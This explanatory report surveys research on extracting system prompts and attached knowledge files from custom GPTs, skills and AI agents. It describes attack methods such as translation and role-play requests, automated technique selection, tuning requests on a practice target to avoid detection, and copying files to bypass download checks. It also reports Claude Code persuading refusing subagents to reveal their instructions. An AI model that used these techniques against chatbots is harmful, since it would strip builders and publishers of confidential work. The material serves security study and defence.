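An unusual detail that keeps recurring across extraction attempts is better evidence that the text is real than a page of generic advice. As an illustration, suppose the odds that a tutor chatbot's extracted instructions are real start at even, and that repeated attempts would agree 90% of the time if they were. If the instructions say to be patient and explain clearly, invented versions might agree 60% of the time, so agreement raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. If every attempt instead produces a limit of exactly 340 words per reply, and invented versions would agree on that 1% of the time, the odds rise to 90 to 1.

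Extracted instructions are often generic. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agreement to judge extractions from 41 commercial models. They counted all 41 as successes, but classed 68% of the results as weak, with little beyond a basic identity and general principles, and only 2% as verbatim. Eleven models named the wrong developer. Where the researchers could check the real text, the extractions matched it closely, including a similarity of 0.89 with the published prompt of xAI's Grok. They acknowledge that without the original text, their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

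Even a published prompt may not show whether an extraction is accurate. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet through several languages and compared it with a version made public about nine days earlier. The extractions agreed with each other, but all lacked three published sentences and contained one that was not in the published version. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in between, but the model could also have left out the same sentences each time. Similarly, some custom GPTs in the 2024 test revealed most of their instructions but left out the part about secrecy.

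A similarity score can mislead even when the original instructions are available for comparison. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that told the chatbot to refuse to do this scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 27. By that measure, an extraction that reversed the examiner's two-hint rule could score higher than an accurate paraphrase.

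### Comparing the field studies

The studies of published GPTs differ in whom they sampled, how long they persisted and what they accepted as a success.

| Study | Custom GPTs tested | Effort | Basis for success | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* | 216, mostly from a directory, 2023 | Up to three attempts | Reply held the desired text | 97.2% |
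| *A First Look at GPT Apps* | 7,706 of the most used, February 2024 | A direct request, a repeat, then requests in several languages | Script obtained instructions or a replica | 89.8% |
| *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* | 10,000 across three levels of use, 2024 | Up to ten tries per stage, then rewriting by hand | Standard opening, with checks on samples | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 4,648 across categories, published 2025 | One fixed message | Yes-or-no judgement of the reply | 93% |
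| *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* | 96 top-ranked, published 2025 | One basic request | GPT output its instructions as asked | 80.2% |

Repeated attempts explain part of the spread in success rates. Adding the 16 later successes with invented answers to the 77 GPTs that revealed their instructions after the basic request raises the rate in the last row from 80% to 97%. In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, repeating the same direct request extracted instructions from another 148 GPTs, about 15% of those that had refused the first time.

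Popular chatbots may also be better protected. The same study tested the 500 most used GPTs each week from March to August 2024, and its success rate was more than ten percentage points lower than in its February test. Of the 196 GPTs that stayed on the list throughout, 110 leaked every time, 12 never did, and 36 leaked at first but later stopped. The builders of those 36 may have added protection, although a change to OpenAI's model could have had the same effect.

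The table therefore can't be read as a trend over time, and none of its percentages is an estimate for a chatbot in December 2026. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind these GPTs. Newer models may be better at refusing, but greater ability can also make extraction easier. Among the 11 models that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested, more capable ones tended to leak more often, though the correlation was weak (0.28).

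System prompts have changed as well. Li and colleagues found that an older attack became less accurate as system prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and gained tools, detailed procedures and protective wording. The attack also did worse when users could see only the final answer. These results suggest that the early rates may be too high for complex systems, but the chatbot in the study's main experiments still ran on GPT-4o. To find out whether newer models leak less, researchers would need to send the same requests to the same chatbots, with known instructions, before and after a change of model.

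## Automated extraction and its results on recent models

In the 2024 test of 10,000 custom GPTs, the researchers rewrote their requests by hand for the chatbots that kept refusing. Software can now do that rewriting. Most of the programs run a loop:

1. Generate candidate requests, usually with a language model.
2. Send them to the target.
3. Score each reply by how much of the hidden text it appears to contain.
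4. Keep the requests that scored best, vary them and go round again, until the score is high enough or the budget runs out.

The third step is the difficult one, because the program doesn't have the hidden text and needs a substitute for a direct comparison.

JustAsk, which Zheng and colleagues published in January 2026, uses agreement between replies. It picks from 28 techniques that the researchers wrote in advance, half of them single messages and half patterns that run over several turns. The techniques never change. The program learns only which one to try next on a particular target, by calculating a value for each technique s:

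UCB(s) = r<sub>s</sub> + c √(ln N / n<sub>s</sub>)

Here r<sub>s</sub> is the share of attempts with technique s that have worked, n<sub>s</sub> is the number of those attempts, N is the number of attempts with all techniques, and c is √2. The second term favours techniques the program has tried less often. Suppose that after ten attempts on the tutor, role-play has worked in four of eight attempts and translation has failed in both of its attempts. Role-play scores 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26 and translation scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the program tries translation again. If translation failed once more, role-play would have the higher score.

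ExtraHero, published by Li and colleagues in November, starts from a template of a typical system prompt, with blanks for the role, workflow, tools and reply format. The program works through the prompt part by part. One language model sends questions to the target, and another fits each reply into a draft and notes what is still missing, which guides the next question. The program stops when replies contain hardly any new words, and starts over when the draft keeps changing in a way that suggests the replies are made up.

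Neither study sampled published custom GPTs, nor did the other two large extraction studies of 2026 discussed below. The four studies tested models, coding assistants, agents that operate a screen, and skills, so their extraction rates do not directly update the GPT Store figures.

### Four scores that can disagree

Researchers who know the hidden text can measure a reply against it, but the result still depends on the measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, used four:

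- Exact match is 1 if the reply contains the whole hidden text, ignoring capitals and spacing, and 0 otherwise.
- ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It equals 2L / (t + r), where t and r are the numbers of words in the hidden text and the reply, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- Cosine similarity measures closeness of meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when treated as vectors. Two lists pointing the same way score 1.
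- In judgement by a model, a language model (here GPT-5.4) reads both texts and estimates how much has leaked, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the tutor's entire instructions are "Give two hints before any solution. Never write coursework." The table shows how three possible replies would score. The first two score columns are calculated, and the last two are estimates.

| Reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity | Judgement by a model |
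|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, here are my instructions: Give two hints before any solution. Never write coursework. | 1 | 0.78 | High | High |
| Never give two hints before any solution. Write coursework. | 0 | 0.89 | Probably high | Depends on whether the judge minds the reversal |
| Students get a pair of clues first, then the answer. Do not do their assignments. | 0 | 0 | Fairly high | High |

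The reply that reverses both rules gets the highest ROUGE-L score because it differs only in the position of the word "never". The perfect copy scores lower because it begins with five introductory words. The paraphrase scores zero, even though it contains everything a copier needs.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same effect. When they asked the model to reason step by step, the share of complete copies rose from 48% to 72%, but average ROUGE-L fell from 80% to 76%, probably because the reasoning surrounded the copied text with extra words.

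Cosine similarity has a different problem in that a worthless extraction can score well above zero. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a plain request to an agent that operates a phone recovered none of the important terms in the agent's instructions, yet the reply scored 59% for similarity of meaning.

### Recovering the exact wording

The core of a skill is a text file that describes its workflow. Wang and colleagues installed the ten most popular skills from the public directory skills.sh in OpenCode, a framework for running coding agents. Their main target was the most popular skill, which helps users find other skills.

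GPT-5.4 wrote ten basic requests. A program then produced 12 versions of each by combining four settings (a lesson, a hypothetical case, a role-play or none) with three structures (step-by-step reasoning, worked examples or none). It replaced any request that was too similar to an earlier one. The program wrote all 120 requests before the test, so unlike JustAsk, it did not learn from the target's replies.

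The researchers sent each request to each of five models up to three times and scored the best reply. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Model | Complete copies from plain requests (of 10) | Complete copies from all requests (of 120) | Average leak as judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 103 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 95 | 0.90 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 75 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 37 | 0.82 |
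| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 35 | 0.65 |

Putting the request in an invented setting did not always help extraction. Without one, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nearly everything by the judge's estimate (0.95 to 0.98). With role-play, the estimate fell to between 0.30 and 0.42, perhaps because a story about an administrator looks more suspicious than a simple question.

The attack also worked in the web versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and Claude (Sonnet 4.6). In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, exact match was zero throughout, which the researchers attributed largely to garbled characters in the output. The other scores were often very high.

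These rates are for a public skill file, and the main test added no wording to protect it, so there was little to make a model refuse. The defences that the researchers tried afterwards reduced the leaks but did not stop them completely.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* tested whether 363 models would protect a secret when instructed to. The models came from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. The test, called Nevan, is modelled on capture-the-flag games, in which players try to steal a hidden piece of text. Researchers gave each model a short system prompt that contained a random 16-character code and forbade revealing it in any form, including translations and riddles. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. A program checked each reply and told the agent whether it had succeeded, which is more help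 than someone attacking the exam tutor would get.

The agent obtained the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not take part, for instance because they produced only audio. The "eight in ten" in the title counts those 17 in the total, and without them the share is 86%.

Extraction succeeded quickly on most of the models. A single request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116, and a request to put them into simpler English worked on another 67. These counts can't be used to rank the techniques, because each technique was tried only on models where the earlier ones had failed. The agent obtained the code from 59 more models when the researcher left it to work alone for about five and a half hours.

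The 50 models that did not leak the code include many of the newest in the test, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and every listed version of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 leaked it. Resistance did not improve steadily, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked the code but the earlier GPT-5 did not. The researchers did not systematically repeat the test for each model and technique, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

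A random code is also an unusual secret, because only its exact characters matter. Nevan would have counted a model as successful if it had paraphrased the rest of its system prompt in full but left out the code. The 50 models may therefore guard a password well and still describe the examiner's two-hint rule to anyone who asks.

### Recovering the meaning

JustAsk's best-known result is that it extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial models it was tried on, but this depends on the threshold for success. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if its replies agreed with each other in meaning with a score of at least 0.7, a threshold they chose after looking at the scores. The lowest score was 0.715. The success rate would have been 73% with a threshold of 0.80 and 46% with 0.85.

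It is also unclear whether the program extracted real hidden instructions. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, where a model may have none. Of the 41 models, 33 responded to a single request to reflect on their own guidelines. A model can answer such a request from what it learned about itself in training, and will probably give much the same answer each time. This would explain why so many of the extractions contained only general principles.

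Extraction results are better evidence when the target's real instructions are known. Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against five production assistants, with 15 attempts each. Two of these, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have public source code that contains their real instructions. JustAsk's extractions had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. For the three closed-source assistants, Cursor's coding agent, Perplexity's Sonar and GitHub's Copilot CLI, the reported scores were between 0.62 and 0.68. Scores in that range are hard to interpret, since any competent description of a coding assistant will resemble a coding assistant's instructions.

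The average across the five was 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Raccoon, a fixed collection of handwritten requests. Searching seems to help mainly on difficult targets. In a separate comparison with three attempts per model, Raccoon did much better than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 (0.95 against 0.75) and slightly worse on GPT-4o (0.70 against 0.73). Combining Raccoon's requests with JustAsk's techniques matched or beat either alone on all five production assistants.

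Zheng and colleagues used a commercial product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as one of the attackers. Claude Code passes some work to subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions. When the researchers asked Claude Code for its instructions, it supplied them at once, but the subagents at first refused the same request. The researchers then told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy on the subagents, and it persuaded them to reveal their instructions. For the subagent that explores files, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.94 to the text that other people had found by reverse-engineering the published program.

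Li and colleagues tried to measure whether an extraction captures the important parts of a system prompt. They had a language model list each prompt's key terms, such as the names of its tools and the limits on its behaviour, and counted how many appeared in the extracted text. Across 150 system prompts given to GPT-4o, ExtraHero recovered 31% of these terms on average. The next best method, a cruder one that asks the model to continue from the start of its instructions, recovered 20% but had a higher ROUGE-L score than ExtraHero.

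One target was a stock-control chatbot for a warehouse. Its instructions were to check a product's stock, forecast demand if fewer than ten units were left, and reorder if demand looked high. ExtraHero recovered the three tools, the limit of ten and the order of the steps, and got full marks for key terms. It also invented duties, including quality control and regulatory compliance. The key-term score does not penalise additions, so a copier could not tell from a perfect score which rules were invented.

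The screen-operating agents were harder to attack because the researchers could see only the agents' actions. The researchers built a web page with their questions and a box for answers, then sent six agents to it. ExtraHero recovered 77% of the key terms from one phone agent but only 4% from a web agent with very long tool descriptions. The researchers also built copies of the agents from the extracted text and gave them the same tasks as the originals. Only the copies built from text ExtraHero extracted chose a substantial share of the same actions as the originals.

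A rival can usually copy a chatbot by learning what its instructions mean, without their exact wording. A rival who learns that the exam tutor gives two hints before any solution can write that rule in new words, and the copy will behave in much the same way. The 2024 test also pointed in this direction, since copied GPTs gave answers close to those of the originals. The extraction does need to capture such details. One that says only that the tutor is patient and supports learning would produce a generic tutor, even if it scores well on cosine similarity. Exact wording matters for things that can't be paraphrased, such as a password, the name of a function that a program calls, or the precise number of marks for each step.

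A translation can slip past a filter and still keep most of the meaning. When Wang and colleagues asked for the skill file in Chinese, there was no exact match in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and structure, but the judge still scored the leak at 0.91 or higher in all of them.

An extracted prompt may also help with an override, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues tried to make chatbots print a set phrase. They succeeded 13% of the time without any extracted text and 77% of the time with text extracted by ExtraHero, but they worded the two requests differently. The success rate was still 41% with text from a method that had recovered less than 1% of the key terms, so the change of wording may account for much of the gain.

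### Repeated attempts

Software can repeat extraction attempts with little effort. If the exam tutor reveals its instructions in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, JustAsk's normal allowance of 20 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. If the tutor reveals them in only 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 2% with 20 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with about 3,000.

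Real attempts depart from this calculation partly because an average can hide large differences between targets. Suppose the 10% is an average over many tutors, half of which leak in 20% of attempts while the other half never leak. Twenty attempts against each tutor would then succeed with nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall instead of 88%. Each failed attempt also makes it more likely that the attacker is facing a tutor that never leaks.

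In the last stage of the Nevan test, the researcher and the agent held about 2,700 more conversations with the 51 remaining models, using forged system messages, invented languages, computer code and many other methods. They obtained one more code. If the chance of success had been even 1% per conversation, about 20 of the 51 models would have leaked. The earlier rounds had removed the easy targets, so the success rate on those models is a poor guide to the rest.

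Repeating the same request improves extraction less than varying the technique. When Zheng and colleagues repeated a plain request to Claude Sonnet 4, the best similarity to the real instructions was 0.80 after three attempts and still 0.80 after ten. Between three and ten attempts, choosing techniques at random raised it from 0.71 to 0.87, and JustAsk's guided choice raised it from 0.76 to 0.89. With only three attempts, the plain request was the best option.

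An attacker can also improve their odds by first building a practice tutor on the same platform, with instructions they wrote, and searching for requests that extract them. Because the attacker already knows these instructions, the third step of the loop no longer needs a substitute score. The attacker then sends the examiner's tutor only the request that worked best, so monitoring for repeated attempts on that tutor would detect nothing unusual. This works less well if the practice model differs from the real one. PLeak, an older program that prepares its requests on a stand-in model, scored 0.77 against DeepSeek V3 in Zheng and colleagues' comparison but only 0.45 against GPT-4o.

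## How attached documents leak

The examiner's instructions are in the model's input in every conversation, but the marking guide is stored separately. OpenAI sends details about the file to the student's browser and passages relevant to the question to the model, and it can send a complete copy to the code interpreter. The guide can leak from any of these places, so blocking one leak does not prevent the others.

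Many custom chatbots have attached files that could leak. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the public records of 651,022 custom GPTs as of July 2024 and found that 154,870 (24%) had knowledge files, with an average of about four each.

### File names and sizes

In November 2023, a builder noticed that GPTs Hunter, a third-party directory, was listing the names and sizes of the files in the builder's own GPT. In *Concerns About File Information Extraction from GPTs Uploads*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, alex-feel explained that OpenAI included this information in the source code of each GPT's public page, which anyone could read without logging in. One page listed three text files, the largest containing 680 kilobytes of podcast material. The owner of GPTs Hunter replied that the site showed only what OpenAI published and that they could not download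 the files.

OpenAI restricted this information after researchers complained, but in July 2024 the public records still showed how many files a GPT had and of what types. Shen and colleagues found the files' names and sizes in a message that OpenAI's server sent to the browser at the start of every conversation. The chat page did not display the message, but users can record the traffic that reaches their own browser. The researchers received the same data when they typed only a space.

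A rule in the tutor's instructions cannot prevent this leak, because the leak doesn't involve the model. OpenAI could prevent it by sending browsers only the data they need. The examiner can at least give the file a random name, as Shen and colleagues suggest. This hides the file's subject but not its size.

A user can also ask the chatbot what files it has, but the answer is less reliable. Shen and colleagues compared the file names in chatbots' replies with those in the traffic and found an accuracy of 84% for GPTs with the code interpreter and 65% for those without it. Some chatbots left files out and others invented them. The code interpreter probably helps because it lets the chatbot look in the folder.

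### Passages that the search returns

The passages the search finds in the marking guide are only meant to help the tutor chatbot answer. But a student may get the passages by telling the chatbot to copy out what the search returned.

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to extract text from documents attached to 25 custom GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Each request combined a question on the chatbot's subject, which determined what text the search would find, with an instruction to print that text. An instruction to copy the preceding text had worked on open models but failed on custom GPTs, so the researchers referred to OpenAI's search tool by name. All 25 chatbots then leaked text, 17 on the first query and eight on the second. Each query produced about 750 words on average.

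The researchers also measured how much of a long document they could rebuild with 100 queries. They removed duplicate passages and calculated

R = total length of the distinct passages / length of the original

Researchers tried to extract the attached text from two custom GPTs. One was a published GPT based on the Harry Potter novels, from which they tried to recover the first book, about 77,000 words long. They built the other from 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles containing 1,569,000 words. They asked each chatbot to write questions that covered its material and used those questions in the attack, so an attacker would not need to know what the files contained. They recovered 41.73% of the book and 3.22% of the articles' text.

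The smaller percentage was more text, roughly 50,000 words from the articles against 32,000 from the Harry Potter book. The articles are also better evidence, because the researchers chose ones too recent to be in the model's training data, while the model may have learned parts of Harry Potter in training. Many queries about the book must have returned passages that the researchers already had. These results date from March 2024.

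Search results could also leak even when the model did not reveal them. Shen and colleagues recorded the traffic from 1,466 GPTs and found that the search tool often sent the full text of files to the user's browser, although the chat showed only the answer. This exposed 55% of the knowledge files in the GPTs they tested. The tool seemed to take the smallest files first and stop at a total of about 100,000 tokens, so longer documents were more likely to stay hidden.

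Shen and colleagues therefore suggest that builders upload decoy files of random text to use up the 100,000 tokens. If the tool really does start with the smallest files, each decoy has to be smaller than the file it protects. A GPT can have only 20 files, so 19 decoys would need more than 5,200 tokens each to reach 100,000, and a marking guide shorter than that would still come before them. Decoys also don't stop the chatbot from quoting the guide. OpenAI could fully prevent the leak through traffic by keeping the search results on its own servers.

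### The study of 8,000 popular chatbots

In *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of leak on popular chatbots. They took the 1,000 most popular custom GPTs in each of eight categories from GPTsApp.io, a third-party directory of more than 850,000. The directory listed 1,331 of these 8,000 as having knowledge files.

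OpenAI offered no programming interface for custom GPTs and blocked common tools for automating a browser, so the researchers used AppleScript, a scripting language built into macOS, to click and type as a person would on three Macs. The script sent each chatbot a request in plain English and a shell command (a typed instruction for an operating system). A second program recorded the network traffic.

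The researchers could not open 165 of the GPTs, and another 24 responded too slowly. The published rates count these 189 as not leaking, so the table also gives rates for the remaining 1,142.

| Route | What came out | GPTs that leaked | Share of 1,331 | Share of 1,142 | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English request | File names and some content | 813 | 61% | 71% | 4,565 |
| Shell command | File names and some content | 885 | 66% | 77% | 5,306 |
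| Network traffic | Full contents | 618 | 46% | 54% | 3,645 |

The traffic figures are the most reliable. For the other two routes, the script looked for refusals, so a chatbot that invented a list of files could count as leaking. When the researchers checked 20 GPTs by hand, they found one that listed ten files in the chat but sent only five in the traffic. They thought some GPTs might be hiding files from the traffic. Given Shen and colleagues' results, the chatbot may instead have made up some of the names, or the missing files may have been beyond the 100,000-token limit.

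Only six of 130 writing GPTs leaked anything in response to a shell command, while more than half did in every other category. Yan and colleagues do not explain the gap. Writing GPTs may have been better protected, but the same result would appear if most of the 165 GPTs that would not open were in that category.

PDFs made up 63% of the 3,645 files. The most sensitive material Yan and colleagues describe is a bank's internal audit records of transactions. Some builders had also put their rules against extraction in a knowledge file, so an attacker who obtained the file would learn which requests the builder had anticipated.

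### Whole files through the code interpreter

The first well-known file leak from a custom GPT became public four days after custom GPTs launched. Levels.fyi, a site that compares salaries at technology companies, had built a GPT that drew graphs from a spreadsheet of its data. Users found that they could ask the chatbot what files it had and then download the spreadsheet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023). The reporter reproduced the leak on their own GPT with a single request. Zuhayeer Musa, who built the Levels.fyi chatbot, wrote that it used only a limited part of the company's data and that "the source data file was leaking", as quoted in InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* (2024). Within days, OpenAI was warning builders that users could download files if the code interpreter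 was on.

OpenAI later added a permission check. The chatbot could still produce a link to a knowledge file, but everyone except the builder got an error when they opened it. This probably explains why *A First Look at GPT Apps*, the 2024 study of the most used GPTs, had little success with downloads. Shen and colleagues then found a way around the check. If the chatbot copied the file inside the code interpreter, the system treated the copy as a new file, which the user could download.

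They tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files:

| Code interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that leaked files | Files leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (96%) | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

Of the 12 GPTs that resisted with the tool on, six had a technical fault that broke all downloads. The other six refused because their builders had told them not to reveal files, but the researchers could still read file contents in the traffic. The researchers estimated from the rate in the sample that about 80,000 GPTs were exposed to the download flaw.

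A builder could block this route by turning off the code interpreter. The exam tutor might lose little without it, but the Levels.fyi chatbot needed a tool that could draw graphs. OpenAI could block the route for everyone by extending the restriction on the original file to any copy, or by never putting the file where a user's commands can reach it.

Many of the downloaded files were not the builders' own work. Two of the researchers read 566 PDFs and labelled 163 of them (29%) as infringing because they contained an explicit notice against copying. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training material for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. The count could be too high, because some builders may have had permission despite the notice. It could also be too low, because the researchers treated lecture slides and research papers as potentially legitimate,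 though the people who wrote them may not have agreed to the upload. When a builder had no right to a file, a download harms the publisher more than the builder.

Earlier studies had reported success rates of up to 100%, but on much smaller or less clearly defined samples. The 100% in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* is based on 24 chatbots, 14 with the code interpreter and 10 without. If those 24 were a random sample, a true success rate of 88% would still produce a result of 100% about one time in twenty. In the paper's example of a success without the code interpreter, the chatbot offered only the first 50 lines of a file, so some successes may have been partial.

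*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* also reports 100%, again out of 24, but its 24 are files from only five GPTs, one of which held 17 of them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* found file leaks in 412 of 1,000 GPTs that its researchers had selected for features such as file handling and code execution. If some of the 1,000 had no files, the rate among those that did was higher than 41%.

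### Files in a shared container

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave each user one container, the isolated computer that the code interpreter uses, and shared it among all of that user's chatbots. The post *ChatGPT* on the security blog Embrace The Red showed that a file from a conversation with plain ChatGPT was visible to any custom GPT that the same person opened afterwards with the code interpreter on. A GPT's knowledge files went into the same container when the GPT first ran code.

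A student could therefore get the marking guide without persuading the tutor to reveal it. The student would open the tutor, give it a calculation that made it run code, and then open a second chatbot they had made. The second chatbot would not be bound by the tutor's rules and would have none of its own against listing files. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* reports a test of this kind, in which the last GPT opened could see the files of all the others.

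Users' files were at risk too. A GPT with a dishonest builder could, for example, read or overwrite a spreadsheet of personal finances that a student had uploaded to ChatGPT.

Embrace The Red reported the problem to OpenAI in November 2023 and recommended a separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024. Until then, a builder could keep knowledge files out of the shared storage by turning off the code interpreter.

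Users can still bring one GPT into a conversation with another. In *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, nynnelucca asked whether files could pass between them. Another user called a second GPT into a chat, asked it to list and compress its files, and downloaded the result. Both GPTs had the code interpreter on. The test does not show that the two shared a container, since the second GPT may have provided its own files.

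### Why a patient user can copy what the chatbot may quote

The examiner wants the tutor to use the marking guide to help every student, but doesn't want any student to have the guide. These aims conflict when a student can ask enough questions, because the student can piece the guide together from replies that each reveal only a little. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines knowledge extraction as a sequence of queries that together retrieve as much of the target material as possible and little else.

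Suppose the guide consists of 40 passages and each question makes the tutor reveal two of them at random. After T questions, the student can expect to have seen this share of the guide:

1 − (1 − 2/40)<sup>T</sup>

That is 87% after 40 questions and more than 99% after 100. A student who works through the exam paper in order and gets two new passages each time needs only 20 questions.

A chatbot that refuses to quote an attached document word for word can still leak what it says. A student can submit several different answers to question 4 and see which ones earn marks. This isn't prompt injection, because marking answers is the tutor's job. The student learns how the examiner judges answers, though not the exact wording, and that may be all a rival tutor needs. The examiner could have the tutor give marks without reasons, but then honest students would learn less from it.

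In alex-feel's forum thread, builders disagreed about how much this matters. One thought it would be tricky to extract a 200-page PDF in small pieces. Another replied that the time wouldn't matter if the files were valuable. Each is right about some files. At the rate Qi and colleagues achieved, recovering their whole Wikipedia collection would take at least 3,100 queries, and more as repeats became common. Under the limit of 40 messages every three hours that applied to Shen and colleagues' accounts, 3,100 queries would take almost ten days without a break. But a marking guide of a few thousand words might take an afternoon.

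A download flaw is easier to fix than a leak through quotation because the platform can enforce a clear rule that only the builder may download the original file. Ordinary software can check this without making the tutor worse at marking, and the same is true of separate containers. To prevent leaks through quotation, the software would have to judge why a student wants a passage, because the passage that explains a lost mark is also one that a copier is collecting. A platform can slow the copier down by limiting the number of questions or the length of quotations, but these limits also affect students who are revising.

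### Which routes remained open in 2026

A chatbot can still leak its attached files by quoting them, because quoting is an intended feature. In its current guide for builders, OpenAI explains how to make a GPT cite or quote its files and does not promise to keep them secret.

It is less clear whether users can still download a builder's original files. OpenAI's troubleshooting page advises builders whose GPTs cannot return downloadable files to check that the code interpreter is on, so the tool behind the earlier leaks is still available. Shen and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI, which acknowledged it, but their paper does not mention a fix or say whether OpenAI has stopped sending file names and search results to the browser. Until someone repeats the tests, builders have to assume that these routes may still work.

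A newer route may be to open an attached file directly from its citation. In *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, the builder of a commercial GPT describes tapping the name of a cited file in the iPhone app and seeing the whole document. On a Mac, the name appeared but the file would not open. The builder had used only the account that created the GPT, so other users may not have the same access. The only person who replied advised treating everything a custom GPT can read as public.

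According to OpenAI's help page on GPTs, the plugins that replace custom GPTs can also contain reference files. The page does not say whether people who use a plugin can open the files.

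## Why copying threatens marketplaces that pay builders

A student who has extracted a tutoring chatbot's instructions and marking guide can publish a copy the same day under another name. The examiner who built the chatbot still has the originals, so the only loss is income. The amount depends partly on how the platform pays builders.

### What platforms promised to pay

In *Introducing GPTs*, published in November 2023, OpenAI said builders would be able to earn money within months, based on how many people used their GPTs. When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, the company promised to launch a revenue programme in the first quarter that would pay builders based on user engagement, starting with those in the United States. In late March, OpenAI began testing usage-based payments with a small group of US builders. It announced no rate per conversation, and there is no sign that it ever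 expanded the test into a general programme for builders. The plugins that are replacing custom GPTs have their own commerce rules.

Quora began with a different system on Poe, introduced in October 2023, which paid creators when their bots led someone to buy a Poe subscription. In April 2024, Quora also let creators set a price per message. A clone earns nothing from subscriptions unless it leads someone to subscribe, but with a price per message, the original creator loses income to the clone's creator as soon as a user switches.

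The newest markets sell skills. According to Wang and colleagues, a dashboard built from skills.sh data listed 90,368 skills from 9,485 publishers on 31 March 2026, with 24.3 million installs. That averages about 270 installs per skill, though an install is not a sale. Claw Mart, a marketplace for paid skills and assistant personas, reports more than 2,000 listings and more than $100,000 earned by creators. If both figures are close to the true totals, the average listing has earned about $50. The typical listing has probably earned less, because a few bestsellers usually earn much of the money.

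Claw Mart sells its skills as downloads, so buyers already have the text and can copy it without prompt injection. Extraction instead threatens businesses that keep the skill on a server and charge people to use the agent that runs it, as the exam tutor does.

### How a clone takes income

A clone can run on the same model and platform as the original, and most of what the examiner contributes is text. If a copier gets all of that text, the original has little advantage left. In the 2024 test of 10,000 GPTs, copies built from extracted instructions answered much as the originals did, though they also had the same names and descriptions. Wang and colleagues consider the written workflow the most valuable part of a skill, because a copier can usually find substitutes for its scripts and reference files. They argue that a copier can resell an extracted skill at negligible cost.

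This is less true of a chatbot that depends on something outside the platform. A clone of the exam tutor would lack the database where the examiner records students' scores, so students who want to follow their progress would have a reason to stay with the original.

Suppose the tutor has N conversations a month, the platform pays w per conversation, and a clone takes a share s of the conversations. The examiner then loses

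N × w × s

each month. If the platform pays the clone at the same rate, the copier earns that amount and recovers an extraction cost of C after C / (N × w × s) months.

*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* gives a rough idea of N. By mid-March 2024, the education GPTs among the store's 500 most used had an average of about 20,900 conversations each. Custom GPTs had existed for four months, so a very popular tutor might have had 5,000 conversations a month. The other figures are invented. The clone takes 20% of the conversations. The copier spends three and a half hours, a few minutes extracting the instructions and the rest on the marking guide, so at $20 an hour, C = $70.

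| Pay per conversation | Examiner's monthly income without a clone | Monthly loss to the clone | Time for the copier to recover $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $50 | $10 | 7 months |
| 5 cents | $250 | $50 | 6 weeks |
| 20 cents | $1,000 | $200 | 11 days |

Higher pay gives people more reason to build the tutor, but also more reason to steal it. At 1 cent, few people would spend an afternoon copying it to earn $10 a month. But a program that extracts one chatbot's instructions can extract a thousand more. If each clone costs $1 to make and brings in 25 cents a month, a thousand clones recover their cost in four months and then make a profit of $250 a month, while no single builder loses enough to notice.

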